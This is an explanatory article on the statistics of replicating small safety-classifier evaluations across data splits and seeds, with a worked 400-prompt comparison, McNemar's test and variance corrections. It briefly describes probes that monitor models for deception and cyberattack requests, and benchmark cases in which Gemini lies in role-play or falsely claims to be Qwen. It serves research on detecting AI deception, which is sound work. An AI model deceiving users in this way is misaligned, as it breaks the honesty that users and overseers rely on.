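# Replicating small safety evaluations across independently seeded data splits

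## Data splits, seeds and safety classifiers

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that someone has already labelled. To measure how well it works, researchers randomly divide the labelled examples into one part for training and another for testing. This division is called a data split. A small safety study often has a few hundred labelled examples, makes one split, trains two classifiers on it and reports which did better. The other classifier might have done better on a different split. One remedy is to draw a second split from a separate random seed and repeat the comparison. What the second run can confirm depends on which parts of the experiment it changes.

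### Safety classifiers and probes

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, responses or the internal state of another model as harmful or harmless, or as deceptive or honest. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prompt-level guard, which takes only the user's request as input, from an interaction-level guard, which also takes the language model's response. The two labels can differ because a model may refuse a harmful request, and they agreed on only 50.46% of prompt-response pairs in the paper's data. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that labels both the prompt and the response, and also identifies whether the response is a refusal.

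A probe is a small classifier that learns from a language model's activations, the long vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The simplest kind computes a score σ(w·x + b), where x is an activation vector, training sets w and b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that probes are inexpensive because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a comparably capable second model read every request could double the bill. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses simple probes, fitted by logistic regression to the activations at the last token of a response, to tell honest answers from deceptive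 ones.

Four measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of all test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of harmful examples that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Unlike the other three, AUROC doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold. In a comparison, the effect is the measured difference between two classifiers on whichever of these measures the study uses.

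Only 3.66% of the pairs that Mishra and colleagues collected are harmful, so a classifier that labelled everything harmless would be more than 96% accurate. Instead of accuracy, they use measures computed for the harmful class. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Two studies that use different measures can therefore rank the same pair of classifiers differently even without any randomness, so a replication has to keep the measure fixed before it can test anything else.

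### Why the pools are small

The pool is all the labelled examples a study has before splitting them. Small pools are also common outside safety research. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) report in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples. Safety research has additional reasons for small pools.

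Labels cost money, and some need a specialist. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used. Attack examples can be scarce even at a company with as much data as Google. The team had 41 multi-turn attacks (conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several exchanges) for training and 400 for everything else, compared with 33,132 harmless test prompts.

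The rarity of harmful responses makes this worse. Mishra and colleagues had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts, more than half of which were labelled malicious, and got 1,535 harmful responses out of 41,944. At that rate, a team that wants 200 harmful responses must label roughly 5,500. Few teams would do this by hand. Mishra and colleagues had a language model judge every prompt-response pair, and two people checked 1,050 of them. The two people did not agree very well on what counts as harmful, with one marking 161 pairs and the other 103. *GLiGuard* reduces the labelling work differently, by sending only the unsafe examples to an automatic annotator for finer labels such as the category of harm. Machine labelling makes a larger pool possible, but it also introduces the judge's mistakes, which resplitting cannot remove because every split uses the same labels.

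Deception is the hardest case because the label depends on what a model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. In one case from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the site is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro says that it is, while also narrating its own posture and gaze. This counts as a lie under the benchmark's rule, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought it was deceiving anyone rather than writing fiction. In another case, a system prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then claims to be Qwen, which may reflect a changed belief rather than a lie. A team has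 to decide whether to discard such doubtful items and work with a small pool, or keep them and accept labels it can't defend.

This naturally leads to pools of a few hundred examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for instance, uses 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples per style to test how well its probes work when the writing style changes.

### Dividing 400 prompts

A split assigns each example to training or testing. Many studies also hold out a validation part for choosing thresholds and settings, so that the test part stays untouched. No test example should appear in training or be closely related to one that does. Mishra and colleagues had seven responses to every prompt, and they split the data by prompt rather than by prompt-response pair so that no test prompt appeared in training with another model's response. Kramár and colleagues report excluding 1,711 of 2,147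 long attack prompts from an evaluation because the short requests inside them matched training data.

From here on, the example is an invented study with 400 labelled prompts, 200 harmful and 200 harmless, written separately so that none is a rewording of another. Each split puts 320 prompts in training and 80 in testing. The split is stratified, meaning that it preserves the balance of the classes, with 160 prompts of each kind for training and 40 of each for testing. Stratifying takes no extra work, though Eve and colleagues found that on balanced data it hardly changed the variance for networks that had learned the task. The researchers train two classifiers, A and B, on the same 320 prompts and test them on the same 80. They tune any thresholds or settings using only the 320 training prompts. The classifiers can be of any type; for example, A might be a probe and B a fine-tuned text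 classifier. For each new split, the researchers train both again from scratch.

In a test set of 80 prompts, 40 of them harmful, misclassifying one more prompt lowers accuracy by 1.25 percentage points and, if the prompt is harmful, recall by 2.5 points. A typical paper reports results for one of the more than 10^84 possible splits.

### Three seeds

The random choices in these experiments come from a program that starts with a number, the seed, and computes a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. A paper that reports results "over five seeds" may have varied any of three things.

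The split seed determines which examples go into each part of a split. Splits are independently seeded when each has its own split seed. The draws are then independent given the pool, but the splits still share examples. Repeating the study with different split seeds measures how much the result depends on which of the 400 prompts the classifiers were trained on and which they were tested on. Because the training and test sets change together, the spread in the results does not separate their effects.

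The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, which can also be seeded separately. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) notes that earlier work generally used a single seed for both, and runs every combination of a set of initializations with a set of data orders. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed. They also made 200 runs with every seed fixed to measure the remaining numerical noise. Fixing some of the random choices reduces variation less than one would expect. In one experiment with short training runs, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that varying only the initial weights, with data order and image alterations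 fixed, lowered the standard deviation of test accuracy from 0.45 to 0.38 percentage points.

Repeating a study over training seeds measures how unstable the training procedure is on one fixed set of examples. Some classifiers show no instability at all. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and a solver that runs to convergence finds it from any starting point. With the settings and the split fixed, ten training seeds then give the same AUROC ten times. This agreement can be mistaken for robustness, but it gives no information about the effect of the split. Eve and colleagues distinguish two errors. One is specific to each fit, and averaging over retrained models reduces it. The other comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. Every fit shares this error, and only a new split can change it. Yet Bouthillier and colleagues observe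 that researchers often treat several initializations as enough evidence.

The sampling seed fixes the random choices a language model makes when it writes a response. It matters when the pool contains generated responses or when the classifier is a language model answering a question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran the same prompts with five sampling seeds at each temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. Depending on the model, 12% to 24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature 1.0, and 5% to 12% still flipped at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from hardware arithmetic and some from the judge changing its verdict, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips for one model. Repeating an evaluation over sampling seeds measures how much the result depends on the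 particular responses a model happened to give. This doesn't affect the 400-prompt example, because its labels belong to the prompts and A and B don't generate text.

A study's noise floor is how much its results differ when only the seeds change. This figure means little unless readers know which seeds changed.

### Four repetitions that share a name

Researchers use "replication" to mean several different exercises. Here they are for the 400-prompt study, ordered by how much new information the second result adds.

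| Repetition | What is new the second time | What both results share |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same split | The training seed | All 320 training prompts and all 80 test prompts |
| Resplitting the same pool | Which prompts are in training and which in testing | The 400 prompts, many of them in the same role twice |
| Using disjoint parts of the pool | Every prompt in training and testing | The origin of the pool and the people who labelled it |
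| Testing on a fresh sample | Prompts that were never in the pool | The labelling rules, and the origin if the team returns to it |

Retraining on the same split can expose a lucky initialization, but if the 80 test prompts happen to favor classifier A, they will favor it in every run. Resplitting the data can expose a lucky test split. It can't show that the full set of 400 prompts is unrepresentative, for example because one person wrote all the harmful ones in the same clipped style.

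To use disjoint parts, the team first cuts the pool into two halves of 200 and runs the whole comparison inside each, with perhaps 160 prompts for training and 40 for testing. The two results then have no prompts in common, but each classifier is trained and tested on half as many. Five-fold cross-validation is a compromise. It cuts the pool into five non-overlapping test parts of 80 and trains on the remaining 320 each time, but any two training sets share 240 prompts. The ranking is based on how independent the second result is of the first, so a team with only 400 prompts may reasonably prefer resplitting to halving.

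Of the four, only a fresh sample, meaning examples that were not in the pool, can reveal a peculiarity of the pool as a whole. New prompts from the same source test whether the result holds for that source. Prompts from a different source test whether it generalizes, but if it fails, either chance or the change of source could be the reason. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose this harder test, using harmless prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding requests as the harmless test prompts.

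Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites Barba's survey of usage, which found three camps. The first uses "reproducibility" for regenerating a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for reaching a similar finding with new data. The second reverses the two meanings, and the third makes no distinction. Desai and colleagues propose their own levels, from repeatability through reproducibility to direct and conceptual replicability, but these depend partly on who does the work. When a team resplits its own data pool, it changes part of the experiment but not the researchers, so the new experiment doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels.

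From here on, reproducing a result means rerunning the same code on the same data with the same seeds and getting the same numbers. Replicating it means repeating the comparison on a different split or on different examples, and any mention of replication should specify which. Retraining on the same split with new seeds is neither. An effect has replicated when it meets the study's stated criterion in every split, or in the number of splits that the study fixed beforehand.

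Both exercises need a record of the original split, which published papers do not always include. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun 22 highly cited AI studies. They found code with unspecified random seeds four times, and a dataset with no description of its training, validation and test split four times. Without that record, a reader who draws a new split cannot tell how much it overlaps with the original.

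## Theory: how one split can mislead

### Sampling error

Suppose classifier A flags 36 of the 40 harmful prompts in its first test set, a recall of 90%. Those 40 prompts are only a sample of the harmful prompts that A could meet, and another 40 would probably give a different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of the difference. It is the standard deviation that the recall would have over many test sets of the same size. If A catches each harmful prompt with probability p, independently of the others, then the number it catches out of n follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of its recall is

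√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/40) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points.

A classifier whose true recall is exactly 90% would therefore score 82.5% or lower on about one test set in ten, and 97.5% or higher on about one in twelve. For the observed 36 out of 40, a 95% interval for the true recall runs from 77% to 96%, using Wilson's method, which suits small counts. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it would take 160 of the pool's 200 harmful prompts.

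The formula assumes that A's errors on different prompts are independent. If ten of the harmful prompts were rewordings of one jailbreak, A would tend to catch all ten or miss all ten, and the real standard error would be larger than the formula gives. When the assumption holds, the formula works well in practice. Bouthillier and colleagues found that it closely matched the spread they saw when they resampled the data for three classification tasks. They take this as a sign that the limited size of the test set explains most of the variation from sampling the data.

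### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

In the first split of the 400-prompt study, A labels 70 of the 80 test prompts correctly and B labels 62. Their accuracies are 87.5% and 77.5%, so A leads by 10 points. The prompts divide like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 2 | 8 |

Both classifiers classified the same test set, so their accuracies are not separate measurements, as Dietterich (1998) points out in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. A prompt that is hard for A is often hard for B too. A's lead comes entirely from the 12 prompts on which they disagreed, since both were right or both were wrong on the other 68. Treating the accuracies as separate measurements, each with its own sampling error, gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference, and by that standard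 a 10-point lead is unremarkable.

A paired comparison uses this fact. If A alone is right on a prompts and B alone on b, out of n in total, the lead is (a − b)/n and its standard error is

√(a + b − (a − b)²/n)/n = √(12 − 64/80)/80 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4.2 points. Pairing has removed almost a third of the error at no cost.

McNemar's test turns the same counts into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two classifiers are equally accurate. Under that assumption, a prompt on which they disagree is as likely to favor A as B, so the 12 disagreements behave like 12 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, 79 have ten or more heads and another 79 have ten or more tails, so the exact p-value is 158/4,096, or about 0.04. This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so the team may call A's lead statistically significant. Dietterich gives an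 approximate version, which compares (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b) with 3.84. Here the statistic is 49/12, or about 4.08, which exceeds 3.84, so the lead is significant by this version too.

The verdict depends on very few prompts. If B had also been right on one of the ten prompts that only A got right, the count would be 9 to 2 and the p-value about 0.07. The p-value depends on the number of disagreements as well as the lead. If A alone had been right on 24 prompts and B alone on 16, A would still lead by 10 points, but the p-value would be about 0.27, since 24 heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin is not unusual.

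Dietterich tried McNemar's test on two simulated classifiers designed to make it fail. They were equally accurate overall, but each did better on a different half of the population, so any test set that drew unevenly from the halves made one look superior. The test's false-alarm rate did not exceed its nominal level, either there or in his experiments with real learning algorithms. But on a letter-recognition task, McNemar's test and the other tests with acceptable false-alarm rates detected a true gap of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

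### Why a significant lead is usually too large

A test that often misses real differences also distorts the ones it detects. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) show how to calculate this distortion. They start from a true effect, meaning the value the study would give with an extremely large sample, and imagine repeating the study with the same design. Power is the probability that a repetition gives a significant result. The wrong-sign rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction, and the exaggeration ratio is the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect.

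Suppose that A's true lead over B is 3 points. With a standard error of 4.2 points, and treating the measured lead as normally distributed, a result is significant only if it lies more than 1.96 × 4.2 ≈ 8.2 points from zero. A study of this size therefore can't produce a significant result that is also about right. Every significant lead must be at least 2.7 times the true one. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the power is

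1 − Φ(1.96 − 3/4.2) + Φ(−1.96 − 3/4.2) ≈ 0.11.

About one study in nine would give a significant result, and the average size of those results would be about 10 points, exactly what the team found. The same calculation for other true leads, with the standard error held at 4.2 points, gives the following:

| True lead | Power | Wrong-sign rate | Average size of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
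| 1 point | 6% | 25% | 9.9 points |
| 3 points | 11% | 3% | 10.2 points |
| 6 points | 30% | 0.1% | 10.9 points |
| 12 points | 82% | under 0.1% | 13.4 points |

The last column hardly changes. Significant results from 80 test prompts average 10 or 11 points whether A's true lead is 1 point or 6, so a published lead of about 10 points is of very little help in telling these cases apart. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%. Power of 80%, the usual standard in public health research, requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. To reach that power for a 3-point lead, with A and B disagreeing as often as they do here, the team would need around 1,230 test prompts, or three times its whole pool.

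The calculation needs a value for the true effect, and that value has to come from outside the study. If the team used its own 10-point lead, it would get a power of about 66% and conclude that its design was reasonable. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this circular reasoning with a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio of births shift it by 2 points or less. Even if the true difference were 1 point, which they think is far too large, a significant result from that survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign.

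There may be no outside estimate for a new pair of safety classifiers. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values, and warn that earlier published effects are probably too large because significant results are more likely to be published. There is some reason to include small leads in that range, because Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variance in five deep-learning tasks was similar in size to the successive published improvements on them.

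Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, writes that he would not typically use the method because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original article recommends the calculation both before and after data collection. The arithmetic isn't in dispute, though, and Gelman's reservation suggests a remedy. Reporting leads only when they are significant exaggerates them, and so does choosing the best of several seeds. A team avoids this selection if it would have reported its first split whatever the p-value, as a lead of 10 points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. Its estimate is noisy, but over many such studies the estimates would be right on average.

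### Noise from the test set and from training

The standard error of 4.2 points treats A and B as finished objects. It covers the variation that would come from testing the same two trained classifiers on other prompts. A different split would also give them different training prompts, and they would come out as slightly different classifiers. The law of total variance separates the two contributions. If g is the trained classifier, then

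Var(score) = E[Var(score | g)] + Var(E[score | g]).

The term E[Var(score | g)] is test-set noise. It is the variance of one trained classifier's scores across many test sets of 80 prompts, averaged over all the classifiers that training might have produced. The term Var(E[score | g]) is training instability. It is the variance, from one training run to the next, of the classifier's true score, which is the score it would get on an unlimited test. Eve and colleagues use this division to analyze repeated splitting. The same division applies to A's lead over B, with g standing for the trained pair.

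The variation among one split's 80 test results is enough to estimate the test-set noise. But one split gives only one trained pair, and training instability cannot be estimated from a single training run, so the usual standard error leaves it out. Suppose the true lead varies from one training run to another with a standard deviation of 3 points. The full standard deviation of the measured lead is then √(4.2² + 3²) ≈ 5.2 points, and A's 10-point lead is about 1.94 standard deviations from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance.

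How much this matters depends on the claim. Dietterich distinguishes questions about classifiers from questions about learning algorithms. A company that makes an instrument for sorting blood cells wants the most accurate classifier it can find, which it will ship in every instrument. A company that makes a junk-mail filter has to choose an algorithm, because the filter will learn again from each user's mail. Similarly, a laboratory that is about to deploy A as trained on these 320 prompts can ignore training instability and rely on McNemar's test. The claim that probes outperform fine-tuned text classifiers is about two training procedures, and one trained example of each is weak evidence for it.

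Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, but he advises using it for the second kind of claim only when the variation from training is likely to be small. His own experiments did not show a problem with the test. Nadeau and Bengio found a problem with a closely related test, a t test on a single split, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset and used them to compare a decision tree with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which they had deliberately weakened to make the two equally accurate. The t test rejected true hypotheses more often than its nominal 10%. A significant result from one split is therefore weaker evidence about training procedures than its p-value suggests, and one split isn't enough to measure how much weaker.

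### Averaging over several splits

Drawing more splits and averaging the results reduces both kinds of noise. Suppose the team draws K independently seeded splits, retrains A and B on each, and takes the mean of the K leads. Let s² be the variance of the lead from one split, with test-set noise and training instability both included, and let c be the covariance between the leads from two different splits. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing by K² gives

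Var(mean) = [K s² + K(K − 1)c]/K² = s²/K + (K − 1)c/K.

If the splits were independent, c would be zero and the variance would fall as 1/K. If every split gave the same lead, c would equal s² and extra splits would not reduce the variance. Splits of one pool fall between these two cases because they share prompts.

Nadeau and Bengio propose an approximation for c. They assume that the loss on a test example depends on the example and the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two splits are then correlated only through the test examples they share. Two random test sets of 80, drawn from the same 400 prompts, share 16 on average, which is 20% of each. Under the approximation, c is the test fraction times s², or 0.2s² in this study.

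| Splits (K) | Variance of the mean lead | Standard error if s is 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 0.60s² | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 0.36s² | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.28s² | 2.2 points |
| No limit | 0.20s² | 1.9 points |

A second split removes 40% of the single-split variance, which makes the extra run worthwhile. The next three splits together remove another 24%, and the five after that remove 8%. Adding splits cannot reduce the variance below c, because as K grows, s²/K approaches zero and (K − 1)c/K approaches c.

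The team still has only 400 prompts, however many times it splits them. After many splits, each prompt has been in the test set many times, and the mean lead settles at its average over the whole pool, which is itself a sample. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, the remaining variance is s² × 80/400, the same as the variance of a single test on 400 prompts. If those 400 prompts happen to favor A, more splits will give a more precise estimate of that advantage without correcting it.

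The approximation can be wrong in either direction, as Nadeau and Bengio acknowledge. Any two training sets of 320 prompts from this pool have at least 240 in common, so the classifiers they produce may share faults, which raises c. But a classifier that changes a lot from one training set to the next will make different errors on the same test prompt, which lowers c. Eve and colleagues measured larger gains from extra splits than the approximation predicts, so the approximation is probably too pessimistic for many classifiers.

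A team can't estimate c from the spread of its splits. The variance it observes among its K leads has an expected value of s² − c, because anything the splits share shifts all the leads together and doesn't affect the differences between them. Ten splits can agree closely simply because they all draw on the same 400 prompts.

This makes a common calculation, which Dietterich calls the resampled t test, unsafe. Researchers divide the observed variance by K, as though the splits were independent, and check whether the mean lead differs significantly from zero. With ten splits and c = 0.2s², they would use a variance of 0.08s² when the true variance is 0.28s². If the leads are normally distributed and A and B are equally good, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would declare a difference about 26% of the time. With 100 splits, it would do so about 70% of the time. In Dietterich's simulations,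 the false-alarm rate also kept rising as he added splits, and he concluded that nobody should use the test.

Nadeau and Bengio correct for this without extra computation by multiplying the observed variance by 1/K + n₂/n₁, where n₂ is the number of test examples and n₁ the number of training examples. For ten splits of the 400 prompts, this factor is 0.1 + 80/320 = 0.35, compared with 0.1 without the correction. The corrected standard error is therefore nearly twice the uncorrected one. In their simulations, the corrected test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal rate. The correction is reasonable, but it has no guarantee because it depends on the same approximation for c.

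### Classifiers that need no training

All of this assumes that A and B learn from the pool. Many safety evaluations compare classifiers that don't, such as two published guard models with their thresholds already set. The team can then test on all 400 prompts, because none are needed for training.

Resplitting adds nothing when the classifier is fixed, because each new split scores it on another 80 of the same 400 prompts, and every prompt gets the same verdict each time. The mean over many splits slowly approaches the score on the full pool, which the team can compute directly in one pass. Training instability is zero, Nadeau and Bengio's approximation becomes exact for random splits, and that single pass reaches the floor of 0.20s². Scores differ between splits only because each split contains a different set of 80 prompts.

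In this case, the right result to report is the score on the whole pool, with an interval. A recall of 90% on all 200 harmful prompts has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from about 85% to 93%. To compare two fixed classifiers, the team can apply McNemar's test to all 400 prompts. If the classifiers disagreed as often as A and B did in the first split, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.9 points instead of 4.2.

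A classifier counts as fixed only if nothing about it depends on the pool. If the team takes a published guard model and picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the pool, the threshold is fitted and the evaluation needs splits. A team that reports only AUROC has no threshold to fit. The evaluation also needs splits if the team uses a language model as the classifier and rewrote its instructions after looking at its mistakes on the pool.

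Teams also commonly compare a newly trained probe against a fixed guard model as the baseline. The probe still needs splits, and its lead over the guard model varies with its training prompts. The guard model needs to run only once over the pool, and the team can then look up its verdicts for the 80 prompts in each test set.

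## Theory: what two splits can show

### How often two tests agree

Researchers who find a significant lead on one split often run a second split to confirm it. Suppose for now that the two tests are independent, as they would be if each split had its own prompts. If each test has power p, both are significant with probability p², exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither with probability (1 − p)².

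| Power of each test | Significant in both | Significant in one | Significant in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 11% (a true lead of 3 points in the 400-prompt study) | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| No effect, tested at the 5% level | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |

A real effect is often significant on one split but not on the other. This happens about a third of the time even with 80% power, which small studies rarely have, and half the time with 50% power. If the first result is significant, the chance that the second will be too equals the power. If A's true lead over B is 3 points, a second split would show a significant lead only about one time in nine.

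One success in two splits is therefore weak evidence for the effect. Two equally good classifiers produce this outcome 9.5% of the time, while a real effect tested with 50% power produces it 50% of the time, about five times as often. For a true lead of 3 points, the ratio is about two. The outcome counts against an effect only when the effect is so large that a single test would detect it more than 95% of the time. In the 400-prompt study, that means a lead of at least 15 points, so a failed second split is reason for concern if the team expected a lead of 20 points but not if it expected 5.

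These ratios hold only if the team planned two splits and reports both.

### The second split of the 400-prompt study

The team divides its 400 prompts again with a new split seed and retrains both classifiers. This time A alone is right on 7 of the 80 test prompts, and B alone is right on 6. The exact p-value is 1, because 13 disagreements can't divide more evenly than 7 to 6.

| | A alone right | B alone right | A's lead | Standard error | Exact p-value |
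|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 10 | 2 | 10 points | 4.2 points | 0.04 |
| Second split | 7 | 6 | 1.25 points | 4.5 points | 1.00 |
| Both, treated as disjoint | 17 | 8 | 5.6 points | 3.1 points | 0.11 |

It is tempting to conclude that A's advantage exists in the first split and not in the second. That would require the two leads to differ by more than chance, and comparing their p-values doesn't test this. If the two test sets had no prompts in common, the standard error of the gap between the leads would be

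√(4.2² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.1 points.

The two leads differ by 8.75 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. This difference is not significant, even though one lead has a p-value of 0.04 and the other has a p-value of 1. It would have been significant only if the second split had favored B by more than about 2 points.

The standard reference on this mistake is Gelman and Stern (2006), *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They argue that even large differences in p-values can be noise, which is a broader point than the familiar complaint that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold, with almost nothing separating 0.049 from 0.051. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. They correspond to estimates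 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If these came from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 would have a standard error of √2, so it would be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

The mistake is common in published research. "When differences in significance aren't significant differences," in *Statistics Done Wrong*, describes a study that found that a man's number of older brothers was significantly associated with his being gay, while his number of older sisters was not. The researchers concluded that only older brothers matter, but the two associations did not differ significantly from each other.

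Pooling the two splits gives a better summary than either verdict. Across the 160 tests, A alone was right 17 times and B alone 8 times, so A leads by 5.6 points (95% interval about −0.4 to 11.7, exact p = 0.11). A's lead was significant in the first split but is not significant in the pooled data, even though the second split also favored A. This happens because a significant lead from only 80 prompts is probably exaggerated, and the second result pulls the estimate down. The pooled data are compatible with both no advantage for A and a lead of 10 points.

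The test of the gap also has low power, because the gap's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single lead. A nonsignificant gap means only that one true lead could have produced both results. When no simple formula gives the expected gap, researchers can simulate it. *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026) measures how much documents help different language models answer queries. To check whether the pattern of differences between models is stable, it splits the queries into halves 1,000 times. Most documents make no difference to most models, so the two halves would agree imperfectly even if the pattern were stable. The paper therefore uses permutations to work out how much agreement a stable pattern would show in data this sparse, and infers real instability only if the observed agreement is far lower.

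### Splits that share prompts

The team's two splits are not independent. On average, their training sets share 256 of 320 prompts, and their test sets share 16. The other 64 prompts in the second test set were training prompts in the first split.

The shared prompts make agreement between the splits less informative, since a pool that happens to suit A raises both leads. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation puts the correlation between the two leads at 0.2. If A and B are equally good, two independent splits would both be significant in the same direction about 0.13% of the time. This rises to 0.32% with a correlation of 0.2 and 0.9% with a correlation of 0.5. These rates are still low, so two significant results remain good evidence that the lead isn't sampling noise. But the calculation does not cover labeling errors or a biased choice of prompts, which affect both splits equally.

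A positive correlation between the two leads makes disagreement slightly more informative, because whatever they have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap falls from 6.1 to 5.5 points, and the p-value for the gap of 8.75 points falls from 0.15 to about 0.11, which is still not significant. When a random procedure draws both splits from one pool, A's expected lead is the same in both. A significant gap would therefore suggest that the standard errors are too small, rather than a real difference between the splits, perhaps because training is unstable or because many prompts are rewordings of each other.

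*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) shows how much agreement can depend on shared data. The researchers learned a vector for scoring responses from the preferences of 941 people. They measured agreement between two such vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. With enough training, changing only the seed gave an average cosine of 0.9999. Across five train/test splits, the average was 0.86. When the researchers divided the people into two non-overlapping groups and fitted a vector to each, the cosine was only 0.37. Some of that drop must come from having less data in each half, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. Still, the five splits alone would have made the vector seem much better determined than it was.

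Although the direction did not replicate across the disjoint halves, the two vectors' scores on held-out data correlated at 0.92. The first half's vector was 66.97% accurate on the second half's data, compared with 67.17% for the second half's own vector. Similarly, a stable AUROC across splits supports the claim that a probe detects deception, but not the claim that it has found the model's "deception direction".

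Even disjoint halves can agree for reasons unrelated to replication. In *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses*, Raju (2026) studied experiments in which a molecule called a guide directs a change to one gene in many cells. He wanted to know whether the affected cells all change in the same direction, which he calls coherence. A natural check is to divide the cells randomly into halves, measure the average change in each, and see whether the two averages point the same way. Raju calls this "circular by construction". If the individual cells already move in the same direction, the averages of any two halves will agree. The change in both halves is also measured from the same control cells.

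A better check compares different guides that target the same gene, because each guide is a separate attempt to produce the effect. In the largest dataset, with 104 such genes, the correlation between coherence and agreement across guides was 0.33. Once Raju controlled for effect size, it fell to 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.23. Splitting the cells had measured how precisely the experiment estimated its averages, but it didn't show whether a different guide would produce the same response. Similarly, splitting a prompt pool written by one person doesn't show whether another person's prompts would produce the same result.

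Teams can also create an unnecessary dependence between splits by tuning a classifier's settings once and reusing them. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that reused settings make the results of repeated runs correlated, which limits what further splits can add. When the splits come from one pool, reuse would also give the classifier an indirect advantage on some test prompts. The team tuned the first split's settings on its 320 training prompts, and on average 64 of those are test prompts in the second split. The team should repeat the tuning inside every split.

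Disjoint halves remove the overlap but reduce statistical power. With 40 test prompts in each half, the standard error of the lead would rise to about 5.9 points. If A's true lead is 12 points, each half has about 53% power, and both halves would be significant only 28% of the time. Two overlapping splits of the full pool would both be significant at least 67% of the time. The smaller training sets may also change the lead.

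### Comparing the decision rules

The team has to decide what will count as success before running the second split. The next table gives the chance that a lead meets each of five rules, assuming two independent splits and normally distributed leads. With 80 test prompts, true leads of about 6, 8 and 12 points give a single split 30%, 50% and 80% power.

| Rule | A and B equally good | 30% power | 50% power | 80% power | The 400-prompt study |
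|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in at least one split, uncorrected | 10% | 51% | 75% | 96% | Met |
| Significant in at least one split, corrected for two tests | 5% | 38% | 63% | 92% | Not met (p = 0.08) |
| Significant in both splits | 0.25% | 9% | 25% | 64% | Not met |
| Same sign in both splits | 50% | 86% | 95% | 99% | Met |
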